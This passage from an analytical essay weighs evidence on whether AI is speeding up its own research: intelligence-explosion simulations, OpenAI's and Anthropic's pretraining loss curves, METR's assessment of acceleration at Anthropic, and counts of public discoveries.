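*K* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate when far below it. Almost all the slowdown comes in the last few doublings before the ceiling. The growth rate is still 99 per cent of *k* at 1 per cent of the ceiling, but it falls to 50 per cent of *k* at half the ceiling and 10 per cent of *k* at 90 per cent of the ceiling.

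The table shows two quantities that start at 1 and initially grow about threefold a year. One has a ceiling of a thousand and the other a ceiling of a million.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 26 | 27 |
| 4 | 75 | 81 |
| 6 | 422 | 728 |
| 8 | 868 | 6,518 |
| 10 | 983 | 55,757 |

After three years the two differ by less than 3 per cent, although one ceiling is a thousand times as high as the other. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold growth in efficiency a year, so they are far too imprecise to reveal such a difference. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that nobody knows when such limits will start to slow the automation of AI research.

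How growth slows matters as well as how high the ceiling is. Suppose the accelerating loop from the start of this section has ten orders of magnitude of room. If we multiply its growth rate by the logistic factor, 1 − *A*/*K*, growth keeps accelerating for about 30 of the 33 doublings. Forethought instead assumes that the return to research, *r*, falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.5, *r* would then drop to 1 after only 11 doublings, and growth would slow from there. Forethought acknowledges that this assumption could be badly wrong in either direction.

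### A simulated software explosion

Davidson and Houlden used this assumption to simulate how large and fast a software intelligence explosion would be. AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and each run draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Return to research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
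| Effect of doubling AI labour on pace, in doublings | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Forethought treats each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress at the recent rate, and attributes half of that progress to software. In 57 per cent of the runs, at least three years of progress took place within one year, and in 18 per cent, at least ten years did. The figures for progress within four months were 41 and 12 per cent.

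The first result depends mainly on the initial speed-up. Since software supplies half of normal progress, a sixfold speed-up is enough to produce three years of progress in one year, even if the pace never rises again. About 60 per cent of the speed-ups in Forethought's range are at least that large, which is close to the simulation's 57 per cent. Forethought's evidence for the speed-up includes a survey of only five researchers, whose direct estimates averaged about tenfold for software.

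The ceiling matters much more for the second result. In 40 per cent of the runs, fewer than ten years of progress remained, so making ten years of progress in one year was impossible by assumption. The ceiling also affects the starting value of *r*. Forethought lowered the median for this value from 1.7 to 1.2 because it expected progress before full automation to use up some of the room for improvement.

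In another version, AI takes over research gradually, starting earlier and with 9 to 19 orders of magnitude of room for improvement. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. This version also used higher values of *r*, so the higher ceiling explains only part of the increase.

One critic argued that the simulation and its formal equations made the forecast look much better supported than it was. The paper gives no reason why better learning algorithms should yield a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a 300-fold or three-million-fold one, and the critic expected many readers to miss how little evidence supported such figures. The paper does say that its exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", but Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider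 than the simulation assumed. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's opening description of what it forecast.

Davidson defended using a formal model because it lets people change the assumptions and see how the results change. When he raised the top of the range for improvements beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed.

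## Whether recent AI progress is outrunning its inputs

If AI has begun to sustain its own progress, capability should be growing faster than the growth in staff, chips and money can explain, and the gap should widen as the models that help with research get better. A speed-up alone is weak evidence of this, because companies may have started adding inputs faster or found a new method that brings one large gain and then levels off.

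AI's own contribution can also be partly a one-off. OpenAI increased the share of its research compute that runs coding models 100-fold. This gave it far more AI labour, but largely by moving chips from other work, and the share can't rise above 100 per cent.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest recent change is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of this loss and urged other developers to adopt the metric as a shared measure of progress. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76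 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the three models gave the correct next token an average (geometric mean) probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fits the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

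Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In their simplest form,

loss = *E* + *k* / *C*^α

where *C* is effective compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and *k* and α are constants. If effective compute grows by a constant percentage each year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. For loss to fall seven times faster, the continuous growth rate of effective compute has to rise at least sevenfold. That means raising its yearly growth factor to the seventh power.

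| Yearly growth of effective compute before the break | Growth needed after it |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 11-fold |
| 2-fold | 128-fold |
| 3-fold | 2,187-fold |
| 10-fold | 10 million-fold |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute usually grows about tenfold a year. If OpenAI's base models had kept to that pace before 2026, the last row would apply, which would mean effective compute is now growing ten-million-fold a year, and nobody believes that. The first row is believable, but it implies that the pace since February is roughly normal and that OpenAI's base models improved surprisingly little before then.

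### Two years of delayed research

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025. Over those years OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training.

The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that a backlog explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods and the company kept buying chips. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months,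 so OpenAI had time to scale up one or more times after Spud, possibly in overlapping runs. On this account, most of the break came from OpenAI putting ordinary human research and unused computing power to use at the same time. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

The numbers are consistent with a backlog. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a year apart, and loss fell by 0.08 between them. Two missed years at that pace would leave a backlog of 0.16, more than the 0.12 or so by which METR's fitted line falls between February and November 2026. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by 0.15 in at most 3.7 years, or at least 0.04 a year. That minimum is about twice METR's figure for the slow period but only half the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

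This calculation depends heavily on one pair of early models, and changes in measurement could distort it. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one produced 5 per cent fewer tokens from the same code, each token would carry more information, and a model with GPT-4's ability would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so real progress could have looked like stagnation. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

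The test sample also consists entirely of code, so a company that put more or better code into its training data would improve its score more than its models' general ability. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The effect of data may be weaker in large models, which can learn from mediocre text without running out of capacity. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much of the work of improving data consists of trying different data and seeing what happens, which automated researchers could do. An improvement in data would therefore be compatible with either explanation.

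Training compute is the most useful missing number. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against it. If old and new models fell on one curve, larger training runs would explain the break. If the new models fell well below the old curve, better methods or data would have to explain it. OpenAI could then resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by saying when it discovered those methods. Discoveries from 2024, when AI was doing little research, would point to the backlog, while a cluster in 2026 would suggest that AI helped make them.

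Future loss measurements will help too. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent pace, but would take 18 months at 0.04 a year. If the recent pace came from using up a backlog, it should slow, because a backlog can be used only once. One very large training run could still hide that slowdown for a while.

For now, the backlog better explains most of OpenAI's break. Pachocki's own forecast supports this. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI had already produced those advances, OpenAI would hardly be forecasting them.

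### Anthropic's loss and the compute behind it

Anthropic is a good comparison because its loss kept falling while OpenAI's barely moved. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll's summary of METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

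The backlog explanation predicts a smaller break for a company with less catching up to do. But OpenAI's delays can't explain why Anthropic sped up at all.

Larger training runs don't seem to explain recent AI progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recent gains in capability have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in mid-2025, took 5 × 10^26.

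Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which would make estimates of its algorithmic efficiency too low. If an analyst assumed 5 × 10^26 operations for a model that took 10^26, the model's true efficiency would be five times the estimate. But if the compute estimates were too high by the same factor every year, the estimated growth rate of efficiency would still be correct. The return to research, *r*, would be higher than estimated only if that factor had grown over time.

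Progress may still depend on compute even when training runs are small. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, and chips that aren't training the released model can run experiments or AI researchers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's record is good evidence that efficiency has been improving quickly, but the research inputs were growing quickly too. The loss curve alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI researchers and how much came from extra experiments.

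### Why capability scores changed at a different time

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up almost two years before OpenAI's loss did. Epoch AI found that the best score rose 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

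Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well each curve predicted the following six months. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). Overall, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times faster than the others. Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, so the data couldn't establish the shape of the growth.

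The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The data also included only about a year from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning best.

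A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, warns that the ECI and the time horizon may share a measurement error instead of confirming each other. Developers choose benchmarks partly in response to what models can do, and the spacing of index scores depends on modelling assumptions. This is a reason not to treat the two measures as independent, but it doesn't explain why the break coincided so closely with a new way of training.

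Reinforcement learning could easily have produced a large gain that won't recur. Suppose it used 1 per cent of a company's training compute at first and 50 per cent later. That shift would multiply its compute 50-fold, on top of the growth in the company's total. Afterwards, its compute could grow only about as fast as that total. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have done much AI research, so AI's own work can't have started the acceleration in the ECI. A new method and the compute that companies moved into it explain the acceleration well.

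Pretraining loss barely reflects this kind of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Their losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, which would make the 22-point gap equivalent to about a 30-fold increase in training compute.

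The pattern reversed in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models fell quickly but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break in trend. Three METR researchers offered a possible reason on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance by reasoning for longer before they answer. Improving this ability can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of tokens in different proportions over time.

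Suppose a company gains 15 points on the index in one year, 13 from better reasoning and 2 from pretraining. The next year it gains 5 from reasoning and 10 from pretraining. Pretraining has contributed five times as much, but the index has risen at the same rate. If this is what happened, faster gains from pretraining made up for slower gains elsewhere. This is only a hypothesis, and it comes from a METR note, which METR describes as less reviewed than its reports.

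The indices might also have missed an acceleration. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". When the best models solve most of the available tasks, a large improvement may raise their scores only slightly. The lack of a break in 2026 is still evidence against a sudden sevenfold acceleration in general capability, but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

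### Whether AI doubled Anthropic's pace

The strongest evidence that AI's own research has sped up progress comes from Anthropic. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result is that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

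Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check it. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about what it meant.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping if METR's assessment is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in it.

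1. Progress in effective compute comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. To double the total without faster growth in training compute, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour must become 2² to 3² times as productive, or about 4 to 9 times.
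3. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra's rough figure is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from their internal models, which is close. But the second step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, its productivity would have to rise 8- to 27-fold, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Kaplan's statement suggests that a smaller rise would be enough. If algorithms already supply most progress, doubling total progress takes little more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress, so the range in the second step narrows towards fourfold.

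A twelvefold gain also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Over the 16 ECI points used earlier, it averages 17 per cent a point, just above the 15 per cent threshold. But the internal models almost certainly score higher than the public model at the end of that range, and two more points would bring the average below 15 per cent.

There are two good alternatives to METR's explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, breaks the ECI down by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. If reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's acceleration, it could have caused Anthropic's too, by arriving there later. If AI research had doubled a pace that reinforcement learning had already doubled, the frontier as a whole would have sped up twice,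 and it hasn't.

This is a serious objection, but Anthropic's pace didn't change until eight months after it released a reasoning model in February 2025. The late gain would therefore have to come from using reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. The similarity between the two companies' changes in pace may also be a coincidence.

Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggested that part of the rise was a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models. METR had argued against explaining the rise by a jump alone, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. Progress would still have accelerated, but by less than METR's central estimate.

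Anthropic's internal index may also measure something different from Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's includes more coding and agentic work, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of the ECI. If so, an AI that helps with programming could improve faster on Anthropic's index without a matching rise in broader ability. Todd thinks coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop, so the narrower index could be the better one to watch.

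Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three links: capability raises the supply of research labour, labour raises total research effort, and effort raises capability. He finds that METR's report greatly strengthens the evidence for the first link but only slightly strengthens it for the second. A doubling of pace rules out the most extreme claims about compute bottlenecks, but experiments could still become the limit later, and some algorithms may need ever larger training runs. Davidson argues that if reinforcement learning caused part of the acceleration, that supports the third link, because the same effort produced more progress.

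That last inference is weaker than it looks, because a new method can make research unusually productive for two years without changing how quickly ideas get harder to find in the long run. Still, AI has probably caused a substantial part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR based its conclusion on more than the graph, and the staff's reports agree with it. The public data don't show that AI's contribution would keep growing if Anthropic stopped adding chips and people.

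### Discoveries that outsiders can count

Public records avoid the problem of redaction. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR researchers Cunningham and Rush (2026) used them to look for changes in the rate of discovery in software security, mathematics and algorithms. They took January 2026 as the likely starting point for AI's effects. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and the researchers warn that mistakes probably remain.

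| Record | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities reported in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities reported in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics preprints | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Gains by the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo a year | No visible change |

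The clearest acceleration is in security. Most of the additional vulnerability reports for OpenSSL and cURL are credited to AI, but the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose much less. People have also spent far more on finding flaws, with Anthropic alone pledging up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. AI made this work possible, but some of the faster output comes from greater input.

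In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush judged in August that discovery had probably accelerated, but they had little firm evidence. More preprints needn't mean more important results, and AI had helped solve only three problems from the famous lists they checked. OpenAI's agents have since produced their proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which was still open in August, and this makes the case for acceleration much stronger. AI's own work is the obvious explanation, since the number of mathematicians didn't suddenly jump.

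Algorithms matter most for an intelligence explosion, and Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of algorithmic progress, including those for chess, data compression, planning software and the training of small neural networks. AI contributed to some of the most recent improvements. For example, it produced five improvements in the contest to train a small language model faster, but together they made up a fairly small share of the contest's overall progress.

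Companies may be making faster progress in private. They have strong reasons to keep training improvements secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public Claude Fable 5 will help with building leading models. The internal gains they have announced vary widely in importance. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up a key calculation by 23 per cent, which cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1 per cent. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that is about three days of normal progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later helped raise the efficiency of text generation by more than 15 per cent, or about six weeks of progress at the same rate.
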